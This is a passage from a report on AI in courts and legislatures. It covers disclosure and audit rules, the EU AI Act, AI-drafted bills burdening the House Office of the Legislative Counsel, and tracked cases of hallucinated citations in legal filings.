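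In Brazil, a judge who uses AI to help write a ruling may choose whether to mention it there, but the court's internal system must automatically record the use for statistics, monitoring and possible audits. Kerala's trial courts must also keep a record of each use, including the tool and how a person verified the result. The losing party wouldn't learn anything directly from these records, but a court could use them to find the affected cases if it later discovered a fault in a model.

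New York may have the records needed for similar checks. Lebovits notes that Microsoft logs and retains prompts and responses from the court's Copilot accounts, and that court administrators may retrieve them for authorized purposes. He advises judges to treat prompts as institutional records rather than private notes. The logs help an investigator and can protect the court against its supplier, but they also mean that the administration could examine how a judge was thinking about a case.

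### The EU AI Act and UNESCO's guidelines

The European Union regulates AI for judges as a product. Its AI Act puts most duties on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, and some on the deployer, here the court. The Act classes a system as high risk if it is intended to help a judicial authority in "researching and interpreting facts and the law" or in applying the law to particular facts. Learned Hand's software would very likely count as high risk if the company sold it to a court in the EU.

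The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, exclude purely ancillary administrative work that doesn't affect individual cases, such as anonymizing judgments or communication between staff. Article 6 also exempts systems that pose no significant risk because they perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already completed, detect patterns in past decisions, or prepare for an assessment. Brazil's low-risk list closely resembles these exceptions.

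It is hard to say how far the exemption for preparatory work covers legal research. The Act expressly names research as a high-risk use, but a vendor could argue that a tool that only collects cases is exempt because it prepares for the judge's assessment. The exemption does not cover a system that materially influences the outcome, and a search tool that hides one side of an unsettled question could do so. The vendor is the first to assess whether its own product is exempt.

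For a high-risk system, the provider must manage risks, document the system, keep it accurate and design it so that people can oversee it. The court must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and assess its effects on fundamental rights before first use. These duties were to apply from August 2, 2026, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027. Under the original Act, products intended for public authorities that were already on the market had until August 2030 to comply.

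A judge's private use of a chatbot fits this scheme poorly. The classification depends mainly on the purpose the provider intended, and the provider of a general chatbot may not intend it for judges. If a court repurposes a general system for a high-risk use, the Act can treat the court as the provider, with all of a provider's duties. It is less clear how this would apply to one judge with a personal account.

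UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, published broader but nonbinding advice in December 2025. Its *Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* set out fifteen principles, including human oversight, transparency and auditability, with separate recommendations for court organizations and individual judges. In an earlier UNESCO survey of judges, prosecutors and other justice workers in 96 countries, 44 percent had used AI tools for work, but only 9 percent said their organization had issued guidelines or provided training, which suggests why UNESCO saw a need for guidance. Courts with no rules of their own can start from these principles, but no one can enforce them against a supplier.

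### Vendor changes and reliance on one supplier

Of the five policies in the table, only Brazil's clearly addresses both a change in the model and dependence on a supplier. Article 21 of the resolution requires electronic case systems that use AI to show on their main screen which models and versions they run. The court must update this information at least once a year, or "sempre que houver alteração significativa nos modelos ou em suas versões" (whenever there is a significant change in the models or their versions). If a product's license prevents the court from depositing its code in the national registry, a related clause requires the court to name the language models and other components in the product, with their versions and suppliers.

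Article 38 allows courts' AI models to use commercial tools or open-source software if, among other conditions, these "garantam a não-dependência tecnológica" (guarantee technological non-dependence). This is the most direct treatment of dependence in any of the five policies, but the Conselho Nacional de Justiça doesn't define the phrase. A court could read it as requiring a second supplier, data it can take elsewhere, or merely a contract it can end. A separate article makes the idea somewhat more concrete by limiting courts to open-source or commercial products that they can adapt to local needs.

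Courts must also check that an AI system is compatible with fundamental rights when it is updated or retrained, and the national committee can revisit its decision on a commercial tool if the supplier changes the terms of use. The resolution doesn't explicitly require vendors to warn courts before changing a model, or give courts a right to keep the old version. A court can't update the version shown on its screen if nobody tells it that the version has changed. The display rule applies to court case systems, so it wouldn't cover a chatbot that a judge pays for herself.

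The appendix to New York's policy names GPT-4o as the model behind Copilot Chat and warns that some listed tools "may become unavailable at a later date." But the policy doesn't require the court to retest a product when Microsoft replaces the model inside it. The court's contract with Microsoft may address this.

When the District of Columbia's courts launched an internal chatbot in 2026, a judge on their AI task force declined to say which language model it used, citing security, as Murph reports. The chatbot helps staff find court policies, so it has little effect on litigants. But if the courts also withheld the name of the model behind a drafting tool, outside researchers couldn't test that model or find out whether other courts relied on it too.

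Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must complete a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. For judicial systems, the provider carries out this assessment itself. Changes that it planned and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications, so a provider with a broad enough plan might update its model repeatedly without a new assessment.

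In the United States, the Illinois Supreme Court (2026) announced a standing committee on November 24, 2026, to recommend safeguards and study how AI can help courts while preserving "accuracy, fairness, and judicial independence." The committee is only now starting work. Its 18 members include judges, lawyers, academics and at least two employees of legal technology companies, Spellbook and HaystackID. These employees can explain how vendors build and update products, but the court will need to handle any conflict of interest if the committee advises on what to buy.

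### Rules for lawyers' filings are separate

Courts regulate lawyers and parties under different rules from those for judges and staff, and these rules often treat disclosure differently. In New York, Part 161, in effect since June 1, 2026, lets lawyers use AI to prepare their papers without disclosing it (New York State Unified Court System, 2026), but they must review the result carefully. Lawyers aren't limited to the list of approved tools that judges must use.

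Individual New York judges can add their own requirements. Lebovits describes one in Brooklyn who requires lawyers to name the AI tool they used, identify the affected passages and certify that they checked them. The state's policy for judges does not require them to tell lawyers when AI helped draft an order. Lebovits opposes a blanket disclosure rule for filings because lawyers already vouch for what they sign and may not know that ordinary software contains AI. UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026) finds a similar problem in US judges' orders, some of which require disclosure of any "AI," a term broad enough to include the search ranking that Westlaw and Lexis have used for decades.

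England may treat evidence more strictly than legal argument. In October 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, recommended that witnesses and experts declare any use of AI to prepare their statements and reports, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). The distinction makes sense because a witness statement is supposed to be the witness's own account, whereas a judge can check a legal argument by looking up the law.

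US federal courts have struggled to agree on new rules. The Fifth Circuit, an appeals court, proposed in 2023 that lawyers certify either that they had not used AI or that a person had checked its output. It dropped the idea in June 2024 after lawyers objected that they were already responsible for accuracy. Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, published in August 2025, would apply the reliability test for expert testimony to some machine-generated evidence.

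By late 2026 the judiciary's wider AI rulemaking had stalled over the burden on litigators, the slow pace of policymaking and the difficulty of defining AI. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if Rule 707 survives, it would govern only the evidence that parties offer in court. Voluntary guidance and local policies would still govern judges' use of AI in chambers.

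## AI drafting in legislatures: the rules and the errors

Many parliaments are still working out rules for the AI they use. In May 2026, the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the global organization of national parliaments, helped bring officials from 23 parliaments together in Rome to compare their progress and failures. The IPU's account of the meeting, *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026), includes preliminary data in which 88 percent of parliaments report using AI. The figure doesn't separate drafting from other uses, such as transcribing debates.

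COSAC, the conference of the parliaments' EU affairs committees, surveyed parliaments in the European Union for its *45th Bi-annual Report*. Of the 36 parliaments and chambers that answered a question about AI tools, 27 had developed or adopted at least one. Seventeen used commercial products or tools that outsiders had developed, and twelve had built their own. Finland's parliament and the European Parliament did both.

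Of the 30 respondents that described what their tools were for, 18 named drafting or summarizing documents. The questionnaire combined the two tasks, so some of the 18 may only summarize. When COSAC asked about benefits, 24 of 33 respondents said AI saved time in drafting or research. Twenty-six of 33 named accuracy or reliability as one of the main challenges. Italy's Senate also mentioned the misuse of AI for procedural obstruction, a risk that courts face less directly. For example, a party could generate thousands of amendments to delay a vote.

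Lawmakers themselves get less training than their staff. Eighteen respondents had trained only staff, while seven had trained both staff and members.

### The rules parliaments have written

The international guidance is voluntary. The IPU (2024) guidelines, published that December, recommend small pilot projects, uses with clear benefits and manageable risks, and strong human oversight. One part, *Risks and challenges for parliaments*, advises parliaments to set rules for disclosing AI use in the legislative process and to be "extremely cautious" about putting AI into core legislative systems for now. Yet the IPU also published model uses of AI that include drafting bills and amendments. A parliament could follow both pieces of advice by first testing a drafting tool on old bills, where mistakes would do no harm.

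Some parliaments have adopted their own rules on AI use. COSAC reports that the office that runs the Sejm, the lower house of Poland's parliament, adopted binding rules for its employees in November 2025. They cover AI from outside suppliers, AI that runs on open-source software and AI built into ordinary office programs. Staff may not notice the built-in kind, just as court staff may not notice the AI in Westlaw.

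Chile's Chamber of Deputies regulates documents rather than AI tools. *From Shadow to Institutional AI* (Rey, 2026) reports that every institutional document must carry a color-coded declaration of how far AI was involved. Nobody may cite a fully automated document as an official source, however good it is. The rule gives readers information that most courts don't give the parties. But it relies on authors to report their AI use honestly, and a little human editing might move a document out of the strictest category. California's label for court documents has a similar weakness.

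Rey also describes an argument for less review from Mark Egge, who calls himself an AI evangelist. At a meeting of US state legislatures in July 2026, Egge said that requiring a person to check everything was becoming outdated. He wants the amount of review to depend on the stakes of the decision. This would save time on routine work, but in legislation the stakes can be hard to see in advance, since changing one letter can alter who a law covers.

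The IPU found that staff and members often use AI informally and don't declare it, which it calls "shadow AI." Several parliaments told the meeting that offering a supported alternative worked better than a ban. Some members buy AI tools themselves, which can create unexpected procurement duties for a parliament.

One parliament at the Rome meeting had seen a commercial AI model switched off with little warning. The IPU doesn't name the parliament or explain who switched it off, why, or what work stopped as a result. The case is evidence that a legislature can suddenly lose a model it relies on, but not that a supplier has influenced the content of a law.

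### From novelty to routine in the US Congress

In 2023, legislation written by AI was unusual enough to make news. McQue, in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, recalls that Ted Lieu, a California congressman, used ChatGPT that year to write a resolution supporting Congress's attention to AI. Lieu disclosed that he had used it and called the resolution the first federal legislation written by AI. Resolutions of that kind are not binding.

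In October 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance that ChatGPT had written. The ordinance stopped the city from charging residents to replace stolen water meters. Ramiro Rosário, the councillor who proposed it, had not changed the text. His colleagues could read and debate every word before voting, but he revealed that ChatGPT had written it only after it became law in November.

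Congressional staff now use AI for ordinary work. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026) reports that people in both chambers use ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, among other tools. A Republican aide told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he writes amendments to spending bills with Copilot. His subcommittee had also used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and help write the lawmakers' questions. Some offices are building their own tools. At a June 2026 hearing, Bryan Steil, the chairman of the Committee on House Administration, described one in Representative Keith Self's office that summarizes newly introduced bills.

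These aides know that the tools make mistakes, including inventing bills. Their caution depends partly on their own habits. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes an aide named Broome who, by her own rule, will ask Claude for a reporter's email address but won't let it write the email or anything else in her boss's name.

The House administration has focused on providing Copilot. In *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Wilson told House appropriators that the rollout was advancing steadily and that official training began in February 2026. Microsoft delivers that training. Wilson works for the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that also trains congressional staff, and she said staff in every session she taught were unsure what they were allowed to do. A vendor can explain its own product well but has little reason to teach staff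 when to use a competitor's product or no AI at all.

The House is slow to approve other products. According to Wilson, it puts every technology submission through the same review regardless of risk. Reviews of more than a year are not uncommon, and some companies never get a formal answer. She presents this as an efficiency problem, but it can also reduce choice. While a rival product waits for approval, staff learn to work with the one they already have, or they use the rival's public version without permission.

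### How one letter can change who a law covers

Invented cases are the best-known AI error in court documents. Errors in a bill can be harder to notice, because statutes rely on definitions and references to other sections.

In an invented example, a federal law requires employers to give workers paid sick leave. Section 2(b) originally defined a "large employer" as one with 50 or more workers, and section 2(c) defined a "small employer" as one with fewer. Last year Congress added a definition at the top of the list, so "large employer" is now in section 2(c) and "small employer" is in section 2(d).

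Suppose a lawmaker wants to exempt small employers from the duty in section 5 to provide leave, and her aide asks a chatbot for the legal text. The model was trained on copies of the law that predate last year's change, so it writes, "Section 5 shall not apply to an employer described in section 2(c)." Under the current law, that wording would exempt a warehouse chain with 3,000 workers but still require a bakery with 30 workers to provide the leave.

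A search for hallucinations wouldn't find this mistake, because both sections exist and the sentence is in the right form. To catch it, the aide would have to read section 2(c) of the current law. If she asks the chatbot for a summary instead, its summary may well describe the amendment as exempting small employers, since that is what she requested. Lawmakers who read only the summary could then vote for the opposite of what they intended.

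Suppose another aide spots the wrong reference and replaces it with ordinary words: "Section 5 shall not apply to a small business." The law defines "small employer" but not "small business." A 20-worker shop in a national chain may or may not qualify, depending on whether one counts the workers in the shop or in the whole chain. Congress has left that choice to the agency that enforces the law, and eventually to a judge.

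Human drafters also make both mistakes. Professional drafters try to catch them before the vote by checking each reference and asking the sponsor exactly whom she wants to exempt. Once the bill is law, a court may correct an obvious slip, but only if someone brings a case, and judges are often reluctant to depart from the words that a legislature passed.

### The House Office of the Legislative Counsel

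The Office of the Legislative Counsel drafts bills for the US House. In August 2026, Owen Dahlkamp of Politico reported that AI-written drafts were straining the office, based on interviews with eight current and former officials who had worked with it. Four congressional staffers involved in drafting also told Politico that AI use was becoming routine, and one called it "absolutely terrifying." *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* (Stan, 2026) summarizes Dahlkamp's reporting.

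A person who had advised the office on AI said its lawyers spend longer fixing AI-drafted legislation than they would need to write it from scratch. This is one anonymous adviser's estimate, and Stan cites no records of how long either job takes. Politico gave several sources anonymity because they lacked permission to speak publicly, so outsiders can't easily check what they said.

The claim is plausible, however. A lawyer who starts from an idea can ask the sponsor what she wants and then choose the words. If the starting point is AI text instead, the lawyer has to work out which provisions the sponsor chose and which the model added, and check every reference, so the time the aide saved can become extra work for the lawyer.

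Some of the drafts come from outside Congress. Gizmodo's *'It's Absolutely Terrifying'* reports one source's complaint that outside people and organizations now use Claude or ChatGPT to draft legislative language. Interest groups sent lawmakers ready-made bills long before AI, but now someone with no drafting experience can produce text that looks professional.

Wade Ballou, who led the office from 2016 to 2024, told Politico that he expects AI to miss distinctions such as those between a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion and a grant. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) quotes him on this example.

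Whether Congress provides help through a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant affects who gets the money. Suppose Congress wants to help families insulate their homes. A $1,000 credit takes $1,000 off a family's tax bill, while a $1,000 deduction reduces its taxable income and saves $220 if the family pays tax at 22 percent. A family that owes no income tax gets nothing from the deduction, and nothing from the credit unless the law makes it refundable, but it could still receive a grant. An exclusion would leave certain income, such as a rebate from an energy company, untaxed. A current model can probably explain all four options if asked. The greater danger is that a legislative aide doesn't know to ask and accepts whichever option appears in the model's draft.

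#### How much of the workload comes from AI

The office was busy before AI drafts arrived. In *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, Burke told House appropriators in April 2025 that the office had prepared 30,494 bills during the 118th Congress (2023 and 2024). Members introduced 10,564 bills in that period, so the office prepared nearly three for every one introduced. It also prepared 21,484 amendments, 46 percent more than in the 114th Congress eight years earlier. Stan reports that Burke, who now leads the office, repeated these totals in March 2026.

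The totals measure demand for drafting, not AI use. Burke's figures for earlier years show that the growth began well before chatbots became common.

| Congress | Bills introduced in the House | Attorneys in the office | Their average experience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 115th (2017–18) | 7,401 | 47 | 15.5 years |
| 116th (2019–20) | 9,067 | 53 | 12.8 years |
| 117th (2021–22) | 9,709 | 59 | 12.3 years |
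| 118th (2023–24) | 10,564 | 68 | 11.4 years |

The staff figures are from the second year of each Congress. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, just before the 117th Congress ended, so most of the increase in introduced bills came before the release. Ballou (2024) told appropriators that the office's drafts had also risen, from 24,524 in 2017 to 33,321 in 2023. About 60 percent of that increase came by 2021.

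In the first 60 days of the Congress that began in January 2025, the office received 5,623 requests for legislation, 72 percent more than in the same period two years earlier. Burke's figure covers only those 60 days, though Gizmodo presents it as a comparison of full years. Burke doesn't attribute the increase to AI. Easier drafting and the priorities of a new Congress may both have contributed, but the count doesn't show how much either did.

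The table also shows that the office hired lawyers about as fast as the number of introduced bills grew, with 157 bills per attorney in the 115th Congress and 155 in the 118th. But the attorneys became less experienced. By the first year of the current Congress, according to Stan, 58 percent of the office's 78 attorneys had served there for less than a decade.

AI drafts are hard to check because a lawyer has to know the area of law well to notice, for example, that a bill uses "deduction" where the sponsor needs "credit." Burke describes a "training bottleneck" in which the experts in each subject must also train the new attorneys. He adds that heavy workloads leave too little time for drafting sessions with congressional staff, the office's main way of teaching them to understand legislation. If repairing AI drafts takes up more of the experts' time, the staff will learn less and may rely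 on AI more.

#### A route without legal review

By April 2025 the office had also set up its first "formatting only" track, a faster route for clients who already have legislative text and want the lawyers to format it without legal review. Burke reasonably points out that not every client wants a full review, and that the track lets lawyers concentrate on those who do.

An AI-written bill could take this route. In the sick leave example, the office would put the amendment into the proper format, making it look more official than the chatbot's version, but section 2(c) would still exempt the wrong employers. Burke doesn't say how many clients use the track or how many of their drafts come from AI.

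The office itself was still studying AI in April 2025. Burke said it was working with others in the legislative branch to understand the technology's uses, benefits and risks. Wilson has since asked Congress to give the office $50,000 to test AI tools, as part of a fund under which agencies would compare at least two platforms.

#### Expertise was declining before AI

TaxProf Blog places the AI drafts in a longer history. Ward Hussey was the House's main tax drafter for much of the postwar period. Committee members first discussed a policy as a concept. Hussey then questioned the staff about their choices, the consequences and the alternatives before he and a colleague wrote the legal text. In the mid-1990s, the House's tax committee began to require legislative language before its members met to amend a bill. Partisanship grew, more proposals came from outside groups, and the number of committee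 staff declined.

On this account, a chatbot takes an existing trend further by producing statutory text before anyone has settled the policy. This explanation is better than blaming AI alone because it fits the figures on experience and workload. TaxProf Blog also suggests a better use of the technology, in which staff question a model about a policy's consequences and alternatives, as Hussey questioned them, and leave the statutory text until later. This approach depends on lawmakers accepting a slower process than getting a bill in seconds.

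### A chatbot's words in an official summary

In June 2026, Representative Anna Paulina Luna's office submitted an amendment summary to the House Rules Committee with the words "Claude responded" still in it. FedScoop confirms the phrase and reports that Luna responded that "most staff" use AI. Someone had apparently copied the chatbot's answer without removing the introduction.

It is less clear whether Claude also worked on the amendment itself. According to Gizmodo, Luna's first post seemed to confirm that an aide had used the chatbot at least to edit a bill. She then deleted it and said in a new post that Claude had written only the summary.

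The incident is firm evidence of careless checking, but not of an error in a law, because a summary has no legal force. The summary still matters, since a busy lawmaker may read it instead of the amendment's text. The phrase revealed the use of AI only because the copying was clumsy, and an aide who copied AI text carefully would leave no trace.

### The European Parliament's amendments

The European Parliament has tried both to restrict AI and to supply it. In February 2026 it disabled built-in AI features, including writing assistants, on the work devices of members and staff. The Next Web's *The European Parliament pulls back AI from its own devices* (2026) reports that the Parliament's IT department could not guarantee that certain features were safe. The concerns were security, privacy and the opaque way cloud services process data.

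People kept using AI anyway. By July, about 2,100 people, roughly 20 percent of the staff, used it every day, according to *European Parliament builds its own AI platform for MEPs* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on Politico's reporting. At a meeting that month, several committee chairs complained that members and their assistants were relying on AI for amendments and other legislative work. They pointed to a surge in amendments that needed translation, recognizable drafting styles and occasional references to laws that don't exist.

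The nonexistent laws are the strongest of these signs, because anyone can check whether a law exists. The surge and the style are weaker evidence, because political disputes can also produce many amendments and people may mistake formulaic human writing for a chatbot's. Stanciuc does not say how many amendments contained errors and gives no case of an invented law reaching the final text of an EU act.

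Even a harmless amendment takes up the Parliament's time. Staff may have to translate it, and members have to read it and vote on it. AI saves more time in writing an amendment than in these later steps, so an office that submits fifty AI drafts passes most of the work on to others. The Legislative Counsel's lawyers in Washington face a similar problem.

The Parliament's response is its own platform, EPGenAI Hub, which offers models from Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral. Stanciuc reported in July 2026 that the Parliament was still testing it and could begin rolling it out as early as September.

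The Ukrainian technology news site dev.ua reports that users can run Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT-OSS or Mistral Small on the Parliament's own infrastructure. These are open-weight models, meaning that their developers publish the parameters and an institution can run its own copy. Users can also choose ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which run on outside servers. A local model lets users work on a confidential amendment without sending it to an outside company. If they use ChatGPT or Claude, the Parliament depends on its contracts to protect the text.

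The Hub therefore addresses confidentiality better than it addresses the chairs' complaints. A model on the Parliament's own servers can still cite a law that does not exist, and easier access may well increase the number of amendments. With an official platform, the Parliament could add a legal database, keep records of use or warn people about unchecked citations. Users can also choose among developers, although most of the models come from American companies. dev.ua notes a tension between this and the Parliament's wish for digital independence, which had led it to make the French search engine Qwant the default on its computers in June.

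### The Congressional Research Service's test

The largest test of AI on legislative text in these institutions was in summarizing bills. The Congressional Research Service, a nonpartisan agency inside the Library of Congress, summarizes each bill and has a backlog of thousands. Its director, Karen Donfried, told a House hearing in June 2026 that the agency had spent two years testing AI on the task.

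FedScoop reports that the agency tried six models on about 1,000 bills. The models produced 3,000 summaries, according to Legis1, a congressional news and data service. That averages about three per bill, so not every model can have summarized every bill. The agency judged the summaries on accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, and less than 3 percent (fewer than 90) met its standards.

The result counts against publishing AI summaries without editing. It is less clear how useful the drafts would have been to an analyst, because neither FedScoop nor Legis1 breaks down the failures by model or by standard. A summary could have failed because it invented a provision, or because it was accurate but left out an important detail, which an analyst could add in a few minutes. The accounts also don't compare the AI summaries with human first drafts, which presumably need editing too.

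Another limit is that AI improved a great deal during the two-year test, so a combined figure may understate what the latest models could do by the end. The agency plans a new 12-month comparison of ChatGPT, Claude, Google's AI, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot in the fiscal year that began in October 2026. That comparison will have a similar problem if the companies replace their models partway through.

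Wilson thinks the agency's standard is part of the difficulty. In March 2026 the acting Librarian of Congress, Robert Newlen, told appropriators that the Research Service could not tolerate a single hallucination or bad citation. Wilson replied that no AI system can meet a threshold of "100 percent accuracy or nothing," and that insisting on it leaves expensive tools unused. The right standard depends on how the output is used. A summary that goes straight to Congress under the agency's name needs to be very accurate, since lawmakers rely on it to understand what they are voting on. A draft that an analyst will check against the bill could be less accurate and still save time.

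Donfried has moved toward giving AI smaller tasks. She told Representative Stephanie Bice, in an exchange published by the Committee on House Administration, that the agency was dividing the work of summarizing into separate steps. One early use would be to identify which bills are going to the House floor, so that analysts can summarize those first. A wrong answer there could delay a summary but wouldn't put a false statement into it.

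### The Library of Congress's request for its own platform

The Library of Congress argues that part of the problem is its reliance on existing public models that it can't adapt. In *Statement of Robert R. Newlen*, Newlen (2026) told appropriators that this reliance had constrained the Library's AI work so far. He asked Congress to fund a central AI platform on which the Library could train models on its own data, include confidential material where appropriate and protect privacy. The platform would start with two services, one for the Research Service's legislative data and one for the Library's catalog and collections.

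The platform would cost $5.4 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026). "Without an AI platform of our own, we will be left behind," Newlen said. Donfried separately described a need for $1.6 million a year to help pay for five data scientists and AI developers and for more specialized and confidential models.

Confidentiality is the Library's most convincing reason for training its own model. The Research Service promises lawmakers that nobody will learn what they asked, so its analysts can't put those requests into a public chatbot. But Legis1 notes that paid versions of commercial models can also provide a closed system, so the Library could protect its data without training a model.

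The case on accuracy is less certain. Training on past bills and summaries could teach a model the agency's format and vocabulary, but wouldn't by itself ensure that the model reads a new bill correctly. In the sick leave example, training on an outdated copy of the law caused the error. Representative Morgan Griffith raised a different concern at the June hearing, that chatbots might give partisan answers. If the Library started from a company's existing model, as Thomson Reuters did, the Library's version would inherit that model's leanings, though the Library could at least test a fixed copy for them.

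Wilson advises Congress not to pay for custom models through the usual multiyear contracts. She expects commercial models to improve so quickly that a custom one would be badly out of date before staff could use it. She prefers a $650,000 fund that would let eight agencies, including the Research Service and the Office of the Legislative Counsel, try existing products for a year. The fund would leave the agencies dependent on commercial developers, but they could learn which products work before committing to one. The Library's plan would give it more control over its data and training, but analysts might get a weaker model than the ones congressional aides already use.

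## AI errors in court filings and in rulings

Courts have a longer public record of AI errors than legislatures do, because a judge who finds an invented case in a brief often writes about it in a decision. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, collects these decisions in a public database. He started it in April 2025, after noticing how little data there was on hallucinations in legal work. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had identified 2,334 cases by late November 2026.

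### What the database counts

Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. He includes a decision if the court discusses AI use more than in passing and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated material. He also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed, and describes including them as a judgment call.

The database therefore misses every false citation that a court overlooked, or noticed and ignored. Its coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American cases among the 2,184 listed in mid-October. Some entries record only a warning, so the total is not a count of sanctions. Nor can it be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI.

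The total has grown quickly from about 712 in December 2025, the figure reported in Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. But new cases per quarter fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin credits better models and tools for most of the decline.

Some of the decline may disappear as he finds more decisions. Between October 10 and late November he added 150 cases, more than the 117 he had for the whole quarter, so some of the additions must have been older. Still, he told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." The Los Angeles court alone receives about 1.2 million new cases a year, so the errors that courts notice are few by comparison.

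Most of the people in the database represent themselves. *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) breaks down the American entries by who used the AI.

| | 2025 | 2026, to July 27 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People representing themselves | 308 | 405 |
| Lawyers | 208 | 256 |
| Judges | 4 | 4 |
| Experts | 4 | 2 |

Judges account for eight entries in these two years, or less than 1 percent. That count is a minimum, because an opposing lawyer and a judge can check a brief, but a ruling may get no further check unless the losing side can afford to look for mistakes. The federal courts have no better figure. In a letter from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025), Judge Conrad wrote that his office knew of AI incidents "anecdotally" and did not track them systematically at the national level.

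### From invented cases to invented facts

*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) was the first famous case. Lawyers for a man suing the airline Avianca over an injury used ChatGPT for research because their subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. Their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* recounts that when the airline and the court questioned the citations, the lawyers first stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He also made them write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

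Courts have since seen subtler errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes that no classification is settled, but that courts tend to distinguish invented cases, invented quotations from real cases, and misstatements of what real cases decided. Invented facts are a fourth type. Some types take more work to catch than others.

| Type of error | An example from 2026 | How to catch it |
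| --- | --- | --- |
| Invented case | An English prosecutor cited a nonexistent precedent | Look up the citation |
| Invented quotation | A federal court in Kansas warned a lawyer about one false quotation | Open the case and search for the words |
| Real case misdescribed | A federal court in California warned a man suing Meta | Read the case |
| Invented fact | A Social Security case in New York involved two fabricated exhibits or submissions | Compare the filing with the court record |

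The English example came from the Crown Prosecution Service, which has its own lawyers and legal databases. The Guardian, as quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026), understood that the invented case came from an AI response generated during an internet search. If that is right, the prosecutor may never have chosen to use an AI tool. Two High Court judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory." A few days earlier, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had counted 100 suspected or confirmed cases in the UK.

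In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed that AI errors often take the form of false quotes or false statements of law (Calvert 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). A clerk who only confirms that each cited case exists will miss both.

Deleting a false citation may not be enough to correct a filing. Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing did not exist. His correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate description of the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

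In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, lawyers deleted fake cases but left in the statements of law those cases were supposed to support. The judge called this a coverup. Penalties and fees came to $110,204.38, the largest amount Vaquill found for any American entry involving a lawyer. A model's statement of the law may be right even when its citation is false, but without the false citation, a reader has no reason to suspect that a model wrote it.

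Courts have also found filings that misstate the case record. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, the appellants' lawyers submitted briefs that cited fake cases and misrepresented the record, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*. An appeals court relies heavily on lawyers to point it to the right pages of a long transcript, so a misstatement of the record can take longer to find than a fake case.

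#### When both sides use AI

Opposing lawyers usually catch fake cases. Peter Henderson, who runs a law and AI lab at Princeton, told Ars Technica that he therefore expected few to go unnoticed (*It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*).

That protection weakens when both sides rely on AI. Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal judge in Mississippi punished four lawyers and canceled a civil trial because both sides had cited fake, AI-generated cases. The case is evidence that the lawyers were careless, but the judge caught the fakes, so the court was not deceived. It would be more troubling if both sides asked the same model and received the same mistaken account of the law, because neither would then have a reason to object. A later section covers how often models share errors.

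#### Sanctions

Langham's figures don't clearly support her claim that judges have lost patience with unverified citations. American courts imposed monetary sanctions in 97 of 524 cases in 2025 (19 percent) and in 58 of 668 cases in 2026 up to July 27 (9 percent). Referrals to disciplinary bodies fell from 59 to 21. The 2026 share of cases with sanctions will probably rise, because some cases were still pending. Courts often order lawyers to explain themselves before deciding on a penalty.

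Most fines are small next to the cost of a lawsuit. Vaquill found a median of $3,000 among the American lawyers' cases with a dollar figure, including awards of the other side's legal fees. But one judge barred a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of his opponents' costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practicing before it for six months. It said it might have been more lenient if they had disclosed their AI use and apologized.

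These penalties give lawyers a strong reason to check their work. Judges who sign rulings with invented cases are not penalized as routinely, although the consequences for the parties are worse. Scott Schlegel, the Louisiana appellate judge, told Axios that a mistake in a signed order is different because "that's the law."

### The orders of Judges Neals and Wingate

Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, "almost" put fake citations from a brief into an order in 2025. He was serving as a special master, a person whom a court appoints to handle part of a case. He believed the citations at first but then checked them himself, and the law firms behind the brief had to pay $31,100, according to Ars Technica's *Judge admits nearly being persuaded by AI hallucinations in court filing* (2025).

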